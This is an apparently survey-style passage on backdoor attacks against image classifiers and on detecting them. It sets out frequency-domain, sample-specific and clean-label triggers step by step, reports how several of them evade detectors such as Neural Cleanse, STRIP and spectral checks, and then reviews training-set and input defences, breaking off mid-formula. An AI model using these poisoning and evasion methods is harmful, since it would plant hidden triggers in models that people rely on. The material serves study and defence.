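Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, chose the trigger's frequencies by testing a clean network. They added a weak wave at each frequency in turn, recorded how many errors it caused, and placed the trigger at the frequencies that caused the most. Poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set gave the attack a 99% success rate. The attacker needs the victim's training data and architecture.

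### FIBA: borrowing another picture's amplitude

The Fourier transform gives each wave an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Phase largely determines where edges and shapes appear. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) keeps the phase and changes only the amplitude. It is designed to attack medical systems that label every pixel of a scan, where a trigger that distorts local shapes could interfere with the task.

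The attacker chooses a trigger picture k and mixes its amplitude A_k with the amplitude A_x of the original image:

A′ = (1 − α)A_x + αA_k

FIBA changes amplitudes only within a square of low frequencies covering about 4% of the spectrum. The attacker then rebuilds the image from the modified amplitude spectrum A′ and the original phase. The residual depends on the image, so FIBA is a filter-style trigger.

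On photographs of skin lesions, with α = 0.15 and 10% of the training set poisoned, FIBA succeeded on 99.5% of images. On kidney scans, it made the network label 71% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney. Blend did this for 68% of tumour pixels and WaNet for only 22%, which supports the argument that moving pixels weakens an attack on this kind of task. FIBA's success rate was only 17% when the task was to find and classify defects in endoscopy images.

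With ordinary poisoning, the network learned too general a rule, and other pictures used in place of k activated the backdoor 83% of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore added training images mixed with other pictures and kept their correct labels, much as WaNet does with random warps. This cut the rate to 7% and lowered the real trigger's success rate by less than half a percentage point.

FIBA is less reliable on ordinary photographs. Qiao and colleagues measured a 69% success rate on CIFAR-10 at a PSNR of 29.7 dB. *3S-Attack*, a 2025 paper discussed below, reports 66% at 15.5 dB, so the two tests evidently used triggers of very different strength.

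### Low, middle or high frequencies?

A change of a given size produces the same PSNR at any frequency, because the DCT preserves total squared change. PSNR therefore cannot show which band hides a trigger best. People are less sensitive to very fine patterns, which favours high frequencies, while a strong low-frequency change can appear as a patch of shade or a colour cast. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) criticises the smooth triggers designed by Zeng and colleagues for leaving such visible marks.

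High frequencies also make a trigger easier to learn. Wang and colleagues placed FTrojan's trigger at different coefficients and left its other settings unchanged:

| Coefficient | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 84% | 81% |
| (4, 4) | 71% | 45% |
| (8, 8) | 14% | 77% |
| (12, 12) | 90% | 97% |
| (20, 20) | 99.7% | 95% |
| (28, 28) | 99.9% | 99% |

The reasoning behind Checkerboard also applies here. A fixed change stands out most where photographs vary least, which is at high frequencies because their power spectrum falls off as 1/f². This reasoning does not explain why (8, 8) did so much worse than (4, 4) on CIFAR-10.

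The difference was also large when Wang and colleagues kept the labels correct, used a stronger trigger and first made the images harder to classify. The high-frequency trigger then succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and the middle-frequency trigger on 53%.

Low frequencies have the advantage when someone processes the image. Qiao and colleagues searched for three coefficients to alter, trying random choices and keeping those that a partly trained network learned best. One version searched only the lowest 18% of the spectrum and the other searched all of it. They then applied three filters that remove noise or fine detail from CIFAR-10 test images:

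| Filter | FTrojan | Low frequencies only | Whole spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 | 6.5% | 98.5% | 7.8% |
| Wiener filter, 3 × 3 | 10.5% | 98.2% | 6.9% |
| BM3D, weakest setting | 15.8% | 99.1% | 13.6% |

Checkerboard has the same weakness as FTrojan, and Yang and colleagues largely overcame it with a coarser pattern. Filtering also lowered clean accuracy, by about 20 points or more with the blur but only 4 to 5 with BM3D.

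The low-frequency trigger changed the images less than FTrojan did, with a PSNR of 44.3 dB, and the network still learned it. Low frequencies therefore work if the attacker chooses the coefficients carefully, though the two groups also used different networks. *FreqDoor* (2026) also reports that, in models that combine images and text, the low-frequency part of a trigger activates the backdoor far better than the rest.

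### Hiding from a spectral detector

A trigger can be obvious in an average of thousands of spectra but hard to find in one image. Qiao and colleagues saw two clear spikes in FTrojan's average spectrum, because averaging smooths out the differences between photographs and leaves the change the trigger makes to all of them. A defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot compute that average. Wang and colleagues ran three standard outlier detectors on the spectra of individual images from a dataset that was 5% poisoned. Poisoned images made up 5% to 6% of those ranked most suspicious, so the detectors did hardly better than chance.

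A trained detector is a harder test. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, tried to avoid one by building the trigger from features of real images. The attacker needs clean data but no access to the victim's training:

1. The attacker trains a preliminary network and picks an image of the target class.
2. Grad-CAM, a method that maps which areas of an image influenced a prediction, shows what the network relied on. The attacker darkens the rest.
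3. The attacker compares the DCT of the original with that of the darkened copy. The coefficients that barely changed become the trigger, typically 1% to 5% of the spectrum.
4. To poison another image, the attacker moves its coefficients at those positions part of the way toward the trigger's values.
5. The attacker limits how far any pixel may change and relabels the image as the target class.

The attack succeeded on 89% of CIFAR-10 images at a PSNR of 35.7 dB, and on 92% to 97% of images in four other datasets. Yin and colleagues then tested six attacks against a detector of the kind Zeng and colleagues designed. The last column covers larger photographs of ten kinds of animal.

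| Images | Flagged, German traffic signs | Flagged, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5% | 0% |
| 3S-Attack | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| WaNet | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| FIBA | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| BppAttack | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Sample-specific attack by Li and colleagues | 100% | 99.2% |
| BadNets | 100% | 99.1% |

On traffic signs, the detector flagged 3S images exactly as often as clean ones. WaNet also evaded the detector well, probably because resampling softens fine detail and the detector looks for additions. The results for FIBA and BppAttack are less informative because the detector may have caught unusually strong versions of them. Yin and colleagues report PSNRs on traffic signs of about 15 dB for FIBA and 25 dB for BppAttack, whereas BppAttack's default rounding should give around 40 dB.

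The detector had not been trained on 3S images, and the retraining experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that a defender who knew about the attack could train a better detector. Activation Clustering, an existing defence that looks for two separate groups in a network's internal responses to one class, exposed the target class in the tests. Neural Cleanse, another existing defence, detected the backdoor on traffic signs but not on the animal photographs.

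### Training images that already fit the rule

An attacker can also leave the training images completely unaltered. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, look for a frequency pattern that many photographs share by chance and change only the labels:

1. From each of 10,000 images, the attacker keeps only the low frequencies at the centre of the Fourier spectrum.
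2. The attacker finds the image p whose low frequencies have the closest neighbours, measured by the smallest distance that takes in a chosen share of the images, such as 3%.
3. Every training image within that distance of p satisfies the rule, and the attacker relabels it as the target class.
4. At test time, the attacker replaces the low frequencies of any image with those of p.

On ImageNet, relabelling 1% of the training set gave a success rate of 99.7% with no loss of clean accuracy. At 3%, the success rate was 100% and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The attack alters the test images but only relabels the training images, so a spectral detector would find no alteration in the training images.

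Natural examples also help the backdoor spread to other models. In knowledge distillation, a new "student" network is trained to imitate a trained "teacher". Lee and colleagues distilled using only clean images. BadNets, Blend, Refool and WaNet succeeded on less than 1% of images in the student, since the clean images didn't contain their triggers. The frequency rule still worked on 97%, because some clean images satisfy it and the teacher mislabels them. When the distillation data covered 50 classes and left out the target class, the success rate was zero.

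The wrong labels would be easy to find in the training set. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so relabelling 1% puts nearly 13,000 mislabelled images into a class with about 1,300 correctly labelled ones. Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the teacher and releases only the finished model, so the user never sees those labels.

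## How do triggers that differ for every image work?

Most of the attacks so far teach the network a single wave, tint or warp. Other attacks give each poisoned image its own pattern, so no single pattern predicts the target class, yet several of them succeed on almost every triggered image. The network must therefore learn something else that the poisoned images share, which could be the position of the pattern, the way it fits the picture, or a trace left by the program that made it.

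### What counts as sample-specific?

Li and colleagues give a formal definition. Let G(x) be the poisoned version of an image x, and let T(G(x)) be the trigger it contains. An attack is sample-specific if and only if

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) for every pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ

Whether WaNet is sample-specific depends on what we take the trigger to be. If the trigger is the residual, WaNet is sample-specific, because its residual differs between almost any two photographs. But Blend's residual also varies with the image, and Li and colleagues use Blend as their example of an attack that is not sample-specific. They treat Blend's key picture, which never changes, as the trigger. By the same reasoning, WaNet's trigger is its fixed displacement field, so WaNet is not sample-specific either. This reasoning could also exclude Li and colleagues' own attack, which hides the same string in every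 image.

To test whether a trigger is specific to one image, the attacker computes the pattern for that image, adds it to another and checks whether it still activates the backdoor. Li and colleagues call a trigger exclusive if it works only on the image it was computed for.

### Random patches

A trigger can vary without depending on the image. The Random Backdoor attack, from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020), fills a small square with random values and places it at one of four randomly chosen positions. It succeeded on 100% of triggered images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Two random squares almost never match, so the attack still satisfies the formal definition.

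In another experiment, Salem and colleagues planted a backdoor for every class at once. Each class had its own set of positions, but all the squares came from the same random distribution, so only a square's position indicated the target class. The success rate was still about 100%, which shows that the network had learned to use position.

The second attack, BaN, trains the classifier together with a generator that turns random numbers into a square pattern. On MNIST, the squares looked nearly identical because the loss function did not reward variety. Adding a dropout layer, which switches off random parts of the output, made the squares look different without reducing the attack's success.

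A third version, c-BaN, also gives the generator the target label, so that different classes can share positions. It worked as well with 16 possible positions as with four. When the squares could appear anywhere, both the success rate and clean accuracy dropped significantly.

### Input-Aware: a pattern that must match its image

In the Input-Aware attack of 2020, Nguyen and Tran wanted each pattern to work on one image only. One network computes a pattern p from the image, and another computes a mask m that sets how much of each pixel to replace. The triggered image is

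B(x, t) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

where t stands for the mask and pattern together, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker trains the mask network first and freezes it, then trains the pattern generator g together with the classifier f. For each training image x with correct label y, the attacker picks one of three modes at random:

- In attack mode, with probability 0.1, the classifier trains on x carrying its own trigger, labelled as the target class.
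- In cross-trigger mode, with probability 0.1, it trains on x carrying the trigger computed for another image x′, labelled y.
- In clean mode, it trains on the original x, labelled y.

The cross-entropy loss from these three modes is L_cla. Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, which is large when the generator gives similar patterns to very different images:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The attacker trains both networks to minimise L_cla + λL_div, with λ = 1.

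In this training data, each pattern appears on its own image with the target label and on other images with their ordinary labels. The pattern alone therefore doesn't predict the label, and the classifier has to learn to check whether the pattern matches the image. WaNet's noise mode, which Nguyen and Tran introduced a year later, applies the same idea to warps.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
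|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

These results come from test images, so the classifier recognises matching patterns it has never seen. On CIFAR-10, adding another image's trigger lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Nguyen and Tran do not say in how many of those errors the classifier chose the target class, and how many occurred because the pattern hid part of the picture.

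They also removed each part of the method in turn on CIFAR-10:

- Without the cross-trigger mode, accuracy on images with another image's trigger fell to about 10%, so one image's trigger worked on almost any other. Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly score of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2.
- Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The attack and cross-trigger modes then required different labels for the same input, and the classifier never did better than chance.
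- Without either, the result was an ordinary backdoor with a fixed pattern.

The first result is the most useful for understanding other attacks because it shows that patterns can look different to us and still share something that a network learns to detect. The diversity loss still pushed the generator to produce different patterns, but the patterns were interchangeable.

With both parts in place, the attack evaded Neural Cleanse and STRIP. In a version where the trigger makes the network choose the class after the true one, a 3 × 3 blur lowered clean accuracy to 68% and attack success to 67%, so the backdoor still worked about as often as the network classified clean images correctly.

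### ISSBA: a hidden string

An attacker who supplies only data cannot add a diversity loss to the victim's training. ISSBA, the attack by Li and colleagues, instead uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. It borrows the design of StegaStamp, an existing system for hiding data in photographs:

1. The attacker trains two networks together. The encoder takes an image and a short string and returns an image that looks almost the same. The decoder recovers the string from that image.
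2. The attacker picks one string, such as the name of the target class, encodes it in some of the training images and relabels them as the target class.
3. The victim trains a classifier in the usual way.
4. At test time, the attacker encodes the same string in any image.

The loss for the first step has four terms. Three keep the change small: the squared size of the residual, the LPIPS distance between the original and encoded images, and the score of a critic network trained to tell them apart. The fourth measures errors in the recovered string, which prevents the encoder from leaving the image unchanged.

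The victim never sees the string or the decoder, so the string's content doesn't matter. *GhostEncoder* (2023), which adapts the method to models trained without labels, only requires the encoded information to be the same in every image. But the decoder helps explain why the attack works. It is a neural network that recovers the same string from every triggered image, so these images must share some property that a network can detect. The victim's classifier can learn to detect that property, or a simpler one that occurs with it.

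Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set in each of two datasets. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of images in the ImageNet subset and 100% in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces from which they used 100 people. Clean accuracy was 85.5% and 96.5%, compared with 85.8% and 97.3% without poisoning. Poisoning only 2% still gave a success rate above 95%.

The PSNR was 27.2 dB on ImageNet and 28.7 dB on faces, only slightly higher than SIG's 25 dB on traffic signs. The largest change to a single pixel value averaged 83 levels out of 255 on ImageNet and 91 on faces. Li and colleagues say the images still look natural, but they did not test this with participants. Training the encoder on ImageNet took about seven and a half hours. An attacker can reuse the encoder, because one trained on either dataset also worked on the other, with success rates of at least 99.4%.

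They tested six defences:

| Defence | How it works | Result against ISSBA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images | Success stayed above 95% with 20% of neurons removed |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that produces the target class | Found only a meaningless pattern |
| STRIP | Overlays other images and checks whether the prediction changes | Predictions varied more than for BadNets or Blend |
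| SentiNet | Looks for a small area that determines the prediction | Did not find the trigger |
| DF-TND | Compares how strongly each class responds to an adversarial perturbation | The target class did not stand out |
| Spectral Signatures | Looks for outliers in the network's internal features | Gave clean images unexpectedly high scores |

These results fit Li and colleagues' argument that early defences rely on all poisoned images sharing one trigger. But ISSBA is not necessarily hard to detect by other means, since the frequency detector in the 3S-Attack experiments caught nearly all ISSBA images.

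### LIRA: a trigger of about one brightness level

Input-Aware patterns are visible, and Nguyen and Tran call them unnatural. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, also train the generator and the classifier together, but strictly limit how far any pixel can change. The triggered image is x + g(x), and the attacker chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise

Σ [αL(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + βL(f(xᵢ + g(xᵢ); θ), t)]

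The first term makes the classifier accurate on clean images, and the second makes it assign triggered images to the target class t. Doan and colleagues give the two terms equal weight. The generator g is the one that best makes the current classifier predict t, with no entry of g(x) larger than ε.

Each network's best settings depend on the other's, so training can become unstable, as it can in a GAN. The attacker therefore trains in two stages. For the first 50 passes through the data, the classifier trains on triggers from the current generator while a copy of the generator learns from the classifier. The copy replaces the original only at the end of each pass. After those 50 passes, the attacker freezes the generator and trains only the classifier.

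Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 1.3 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, so the PSNR is at least 46 dB. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the image would leave a change of at most one level per value.

The attack's success rate rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, with clean accuracy about the same as WaNet's. Doan and colleagues repeated the human test that Nguyen and Tran had used for WaNet. The 40 participants were wrong 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. They accepted 61% of triggered images as genuine and rejected 40% of clean ones.

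LIRA's triggers are less clearly specific to each image. Its loss has no diversity term and no cross-trigger mode, and Doan and colleagues do not test whether one image's pattern also works on other images. The results for BaN and for the reduced versions of Input-Aware suggest that it might.

LIRA also evaded Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Doan and colleagues credit the STRIP result to patterns that depend on the image, but the trigger's faintness could also explain it, since overlaying another picture could mask a change of one level. A follow-up, *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021), tries to hide the backdoor in the model's internal features as well as in the image.

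### Correct labels, and the BAAT attack

Input-Aware, ISSBA and LIRA all train the classifier on triggered images with wrong labels. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested ISSBA and WaNet with correct labels on 100 ImageNet classes. They altered 80% of the target class, or 0.8% of the whole training set. Neither attack succeeded on more than 2.2% of images. Making WaNet's warp four times its usual strength raised its success rate to 60% but visibly blurred the images. Amplifying ISSBA's pattern eightfold left its success rate below 2%.

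Zhu and colleagues argue that the correct labels are part of the problem. Their results support this for WaNet but not for ISSBA. When they poisoned the same number of images with wrong labels, WaNet succeeded on 41% to 76% of images, while ISSBA still stayed below 2%, perhaps because it had too few poisoned images.

They also found that a trigger is harder to learn when it varies between images. They took the residual from one ISSBA image and added it unchanged to all the others, making it a fixed trigger like SIG's. They did the same with WaNet. The fixed versions worked better at every poisoning rate, and the gap exceeded 30 percentage points when 1% of the training set was poisoned.

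A theorem in the same paper supports this result. It models the network as a kernel regression, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of the training images, weighted by their similarity to the input. In this model, the expected confidence in the target class is at least as high for a fixed trigger as for one that varies. The theorem also assumes that pixel values are uniformly random and that triggers are simply added to the image, so it applies only loosely to real networks and photographs.

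Making a trigger pattern stronger makes it easier to learn, but also makes the image look damaged. BAAT, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, avoids this trade-off by using existing image-editing networks to change something that people accept as part of the picture. It gives the target person a tall purple "hi-top" hairstyle in face images and makes ImageNet photographs look like oil paintings. The attacker edits only images of the target class and keeps their labels, then applies the same edit to other images at test time.

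| Dataset | Share of target class | Share of whole set | BAAT, VGG-16 | BAAT, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 20 people (VGGFace2) | 80% | 4% | 78% | 81% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 80% | 0.8% | 66% | 59% |

The next best clean-label attack in the comparison, which used an adversarial pattern, reached 46% to 56% on faces and 16% to 19% on ImageNet. However, it could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels, while BAAT had no limit. The comparison did not include COMBAT, which also computes a pattern for each image and keeps the labels correct.

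BAAT's residual differs between images because each head has a different shape and position, but the network has to learn only one association, between purple hair and the target person. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing an attribute that is rare in the dataset, because examples of it in other classes would teach the network to ignore it.

These attacks assume that the user does not know what the target person looks like. But the attacker adds the same purple hairstyle to 320 of that person's 400 training photographs, so someone looking through them could easily notice the abrupt change in the other 80. On ImageNet, 400 of the target class's 500 pictures look like paintings, so the class looks odd even though the labels are correct.

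### The four attacks compared

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Labels | Does one image's trigger work on another? | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | The whole training process | Wrong | Usually not: 88% to 97% of images keep their correct class | Visible and unnatural |
| ISSBA | Training data only | Wrong | Sometimes on ImageNet, almost always on faces | Faint, with a PSNR of 27 to 29 dB |
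| LIRA | The whole training process | Wrong | Not tested | Participants did no better than guessing |
| BAAT | Training data only | Correct | Not tested, but every image gets the same hairstyle or painting style | Obvious, but looks like part of the picture |

Only the Input-Aware attack trains the network to reject mismatched triggers, which requires control of training. ISSBA and BAAT are the two attacks that need only data, but ISSBA leaves wrong labels in the training set, and BAAT makes large changes to most of one class.

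### How specific are the triggers?

Li and colleagues tested whether each ISSBA trigger works only on the image it was made for by adding each test image's residual to a different image. The attack still succeeded on 23.3% of images in ImageNet and on 98.1% in MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset. On faces, the triggers were almost as interchangeable as a fixed trigger. Li and colleagues suggest this is because faces resemble each other. They had also aligned and cropped the faces, so eyes and mouths fell in roughly the same places.

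They then encoded the string in 1,000 everyday photographs from another dataset and in 1,000 images of random noise. At least 99.9% of each set activated the backdoor, so the network evidently doesn't need a familiar scene to detect the trigger. The noise result is weaker evidence than the photograph result, because Li and colleagues do not report how the network classifies noise without the string. It might assign all such images to one class anyway.

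Poisoned data alone, without cross-trigger training, can also produce triggers that almost never work on other images. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) colour the edges in a picture dark red, then pass it through a network trained to restore the original. The restored picture keeps a faint trace of the edges, and the attacker relabels it as the target class. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images. When they added one image's trigger to another, the attack succeeded no more than 1.52% of the time.

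A low success rate in this test does not rule out a common trace, because the test cannot transfer a shared transformation. WaNet's warped pictures share one, but adding the residual from a warped picture of a house to a picture of a dog does not warp the dog. The restoring network may leave a similar trace, since such networks tend to smooth out fine texture. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by restoring pictures without the red edges and seeing whether they also activated the backdoor.

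Averaging is another way to look for a common pattern. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, studied programs that hide identifying marks in images, and averaged the residuals of n marked images:

δ = (1/n)(Σ marked images − Σ originals)

If a program adds much the same pattern to every image, averaging many images reveals the pattern, and anyone can subtract it to remove the mark. This worked on several programs, including RoSteALS, which has a trained encoder and left a grid-like pattern. For HiDDeN, an encoder and decoder trained together, the average went to zero as the number of images grew, and the decoder could still read more than 95% of the hidden bits after the subtraction. The marked images therefore had no fixed pattern in common, but a network could still find the same message in all of them. Yang and colleagues put StegaStamp, the basis of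 ISSBA, in the same category as HiDDeN but did not test it. On faces, ISSBA's high transfer rate suggests that its patterns do have a large part in common.

Triggered images also tend to have similar effects inside the backdoored network. In their work on reverse-engineering triggers, Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with six attacks, including Input-Aware, WaNet and SIG. They identified the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that contributed most to the backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar values in these neurons, while clean images did not. Some similarity is unavoidable so close to the output, because the network has to give all these images the same label. The similarity gives defenders something to search for when the pixels differ, although it does not show that the images themselves share a pattern. Detectors such as Beatrix also examine a network's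 internal features.

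## Can poisoned images be detected, in the training set or at the model's input?

A trainer can search a dataset for poisoned images, and an operator can check each image sent to a trained model. Both need a property that triggered images have and clean images lack. Each detector relies on a particular property, so one that finds an added wave may miss a warp. A detector's detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags.

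### Activation clustering

With most training-set detectors, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data, which lets the attack succeed, and then looks for images that produce unusual internal features in that network. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) points out that this approach assumes poisoned and clean images will separate by themselves inside a backdoored network.

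Activation clustering is one of the earliest methods of this kind. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that the network gives poisoned and clean images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a clean ship by its hull, but it labels a poisoned dog as a ship because it detects the trigger along with features of a dog. The method works as follows:

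1. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, the defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image and reduces them to a few dimensions.
3. The k-means algorithm splits these points into two groups.
4. If the groups are about the same size, the defender treats the class as clean. If one is much smaller, the defender treats its members as poisoned.

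Activation clustering needs no clean data, but it works less well when the poisoned images are correctly labelled, because only the trigger separates them from the rest of their class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) measured this effect on MNIST with a 3 × 3 pixel patch in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. When poisoned images made up 13% of the target class, activation clustering had an AUC of 0.96 with wrong labels and 0.61 with correct ones. At 19%, the AUC was nearly 1 with wrong labels and 0.75 with correct ones.

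The relative size of the groups also matters. K-means handles very unequal groups badly, so the AUC fell to 0.56 when only 2.5% of the class carried the patch and the labels were wrong. At 55%, the AUC fell to almost zero because the clean images were the smaller group, so the method flagged them. The method worked best at roughly 20% to 30%. It is therefore fairly well suited to SIG's original rates of 20% to 40%, but not to Narcissus, which poisons 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 class.

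A good AUC does not guarantee a usable detector either. When the poisoned images had wrong labels and made up 36% of the class, activation clustering separated them from the clean images almost perfectly. But at the threshold Guo and colleagues had chosen using clean data, it detected no poisoned images, because the smaller cluster was too large to count as suspicious.

### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures is a 2018 method for finding a direction in feature space along which poisoned images stand out. *SEEP* (2024), a paper on language models, describes it as using the spectrum of the features' covariance matrix to find and remove poisoned examples. This spectrum shows how much the features vary in each direction and is unrelated to the frequencies in an image.

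For each class, the defender computes the average feature vector r̄ and the direction u in which the features vary most. Each image with features r then gets the score

s = ((r − r̄) · u)²

and the defender removes the images with the highest scores. As Guo and colleagues note, the defender must know an upper limit on the share of poisoned images. The method does not need a set of images known to be clean.

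A short calculation shows when this should work. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned and the trigger shifts the features of those images by a vector d. If the features otherwise vary in the same way, the shift adds

ε(1 − ε)‖d‖²

to the variance in the direction of d. Suppose the ordinary variance in that direction is 1. With 10% of the class poisoned and a shift of length 5, the poisoned images add 2.25, so this direction may well become the one with the most variation. With a shift of length 1, they add only 0.09, and u will probably reflect ordinary differences between ships.

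Correct labels tend to make d shorter, because the poisoned images share the features of their class. A low poisoning rate also makes the poisoned images harder to detect. With 20 poisoned images among 5,000, ε is 0.004, and even a shift of length 5 adds only about 0.1 to the variance along d. If the trigger varies between images and also shifts their features in different directions, the shifts partly cancel, and the poisoned images can't all be found along a single direction.

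Attackers' own tests support this. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested its clean-label attack on four datasets and found no outlying scores that would identify the poisoned images. ISSBA's changing pattern also evaded the method in tests by Li and colleagues. Subtle triggers can cause the same problem even when the poisoned images are mislabeled. For example, Guo and colleagues note in their 2021 overview that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean features poorly separated.

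### CCA-UD: testing what each group does

The 2023 detector by Guo, Tondi and Barni, called CCA-UD, comes from the same group as SIG. It does not assume that a class contains exactly two groups or that the smaller one is poisoned. Instead, it tests whether the features that distinguish a group can cause a misclassification:

1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the features of every image in a class.
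2. An algorithm called UMAP reduces the features to two dimensions, and another, DBSCAN, finds dense groups of points. DBSCAN chooses the number of groups itself and copes with groups of very different sizes. The defender flags any isolated points as poisoned.
3. For each group, the defender subtracts the average features of known clean images in the class from the average features of the group. The result is a vector β.
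4. The defender adds β to the features of clean images from other classes and lets the rest of the network classify them. If enough of them move to the class under inspection, the whole group counts as poisoned.

When the labels are correct, the subtraction in step 3 removes most of what makes a ship look like a ship and leaves the effect of the trigger. If the group is clean, β contains only ordinary variation, such as the difference between sailing boats and tankers, and should not turn a dog into a ship. The test can also work on warps, because the network may represent many different pixel changes with the same internal features.

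CCA-UD needs full access to the network and a small set of clean images from every class. Guo and colleagues used this set to choose a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The table gives their results for global triggers and includes Cluster Impurity, an older method that blurs the images in a group and checks whether the network's predictions change.

| Images, trigger and labels | Poisoned share of target class | Activation clustering, AUC | Cluster Impurity, AUC | CCA-UD, detection rate | CCA-UD, false-alarm rate |
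|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ramp with Δ = 40, wrong labels | 3.5% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 87.1% | 5.0% |
| Digits, ramp with Δ = 40, wrong labels | 18.6% | 1.00 | 0.18 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Traffic signs, sine with Δ = 20, wrong labels | 5% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 94.6% | 6.1% |
| Traffic signs, sine with Δ = 20, wrong labels | 18.6% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 99.9% | 5.6% |
| Clothing, ramp with Δ = 256, correct labels | 6.9% | 0.62 | 0.06 | 100% | 5.2% |
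| Clothing, ramp with Δ = 256, correct labels | 18.6% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 100% | 5.5% |

How well Cluster Impurity works depends on the particular wave. A 5 × 5 averaging filter removes the sine from a small traffic sign, so the model assigns the poisoned images to their original classes again, but the same filter barely changes a slow ramp. The method also fails with any trigger when the poisoned images are correctly labeled, because the model still classifies a poisoned shirt as a shirt after the ramp is removed.

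CCA-UD also detected WaNet's mislabelled poisoned images on CIFAR-10, even when the training set included the extra images with random warps. Its AUC was close to 1 at each of five poisoning rates between 9.6% and 45% of the target class. Averaged over this attack and two patch attacks, CCA-UD detected 99.6% of poisoned images and flagged 0.2% of clean ones. Activation clustering also separated the warped images well at high poisoning rates, so a varying residual alone does not defeat that method.

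None of these experiments tests SIG in its usual form, with a faint wave and correct labels. The sine attack used wrong labels, and the clothing attack, which kept the labels correct, used a ramp that rises to 256 and turns the right edge of every picture white. Its PSNR before clipping is below 5 dB. Guo and colleagues also counted only attacks that succeeded on more than 90% of images. With correct labels, this threshold left between three and five of the ten target classes, and it would have excluded most of SIG's original results. Triggers that the network has learned this well are probably easier to find in its features.

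A 5% false-alarm rate on MNIST is manageable, but it means discarding about 3,000 clean digits. At the lowest ramp rate in the table, the defender would also remove roughly 190 poisoned images.

### PoisonSpot: following each image through training

CCA-UD examines the network after training. To catch clean-label attacks, *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) instead tracks how each image changes the network's parameters during training. Hailemariam and Eshete borrow the idea from taint tracking, a security technique that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. They assume that a poisoned image influences training differently from a clean image of the same class, even if the two look alike.

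As Yang and colleagues describe it, PoisonSpot works class by class and concentrates on the parameters most sensitive to poisoning. It compares the gradients that a suspect image produces during training with those of a clean baseline, then gives the image a score that is near 1 if its influence is abnormal and near 0 if it resembles the baseline. Two cut-offs, one from k-means and one from a Gaussian mixture model, separate poisoned images from clean ones.

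The defender must control training, have some clean images and be able to store a lot of data. Yang and colleagues used 5% clean samples as the baseline, and PoisonSpot needed more than 100 GB of memory even for CIFAR-10's small images.

Against the Checkerboard attack, PoisonSpot detected 5% of the poisoned images and flagged 74% of the clean ones. The method should suit a clean-label attack in which a few images have an unusually large effect. But the poisoned images in such an attack are correctly labelled, so they produce small corrections once the network recognises them, and their influence can look ordinary.

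### STRIP: mixing the input with other pictures

A detector at the model's input must usually check one image at a time. STRIP overlays clean images on the input and assumes that a trigger will keep the prediction the same in every mixture.

It measures how uncertain each prediction is by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability that the network gives to each class, and the sum covers all classes. A confident prediction has an entropy near 0 and an even split between ten classes has an entropy of about 3.3. STRIP averages the entropy over the mixtures and flags the input if the average is unusually low. The defender needs some clean images but no access to the network's parameters.

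An added wave partly fits this assumption. If a mixture takes half of each picture, then

½(x + v) + ½z = ½(x + z) + ½v

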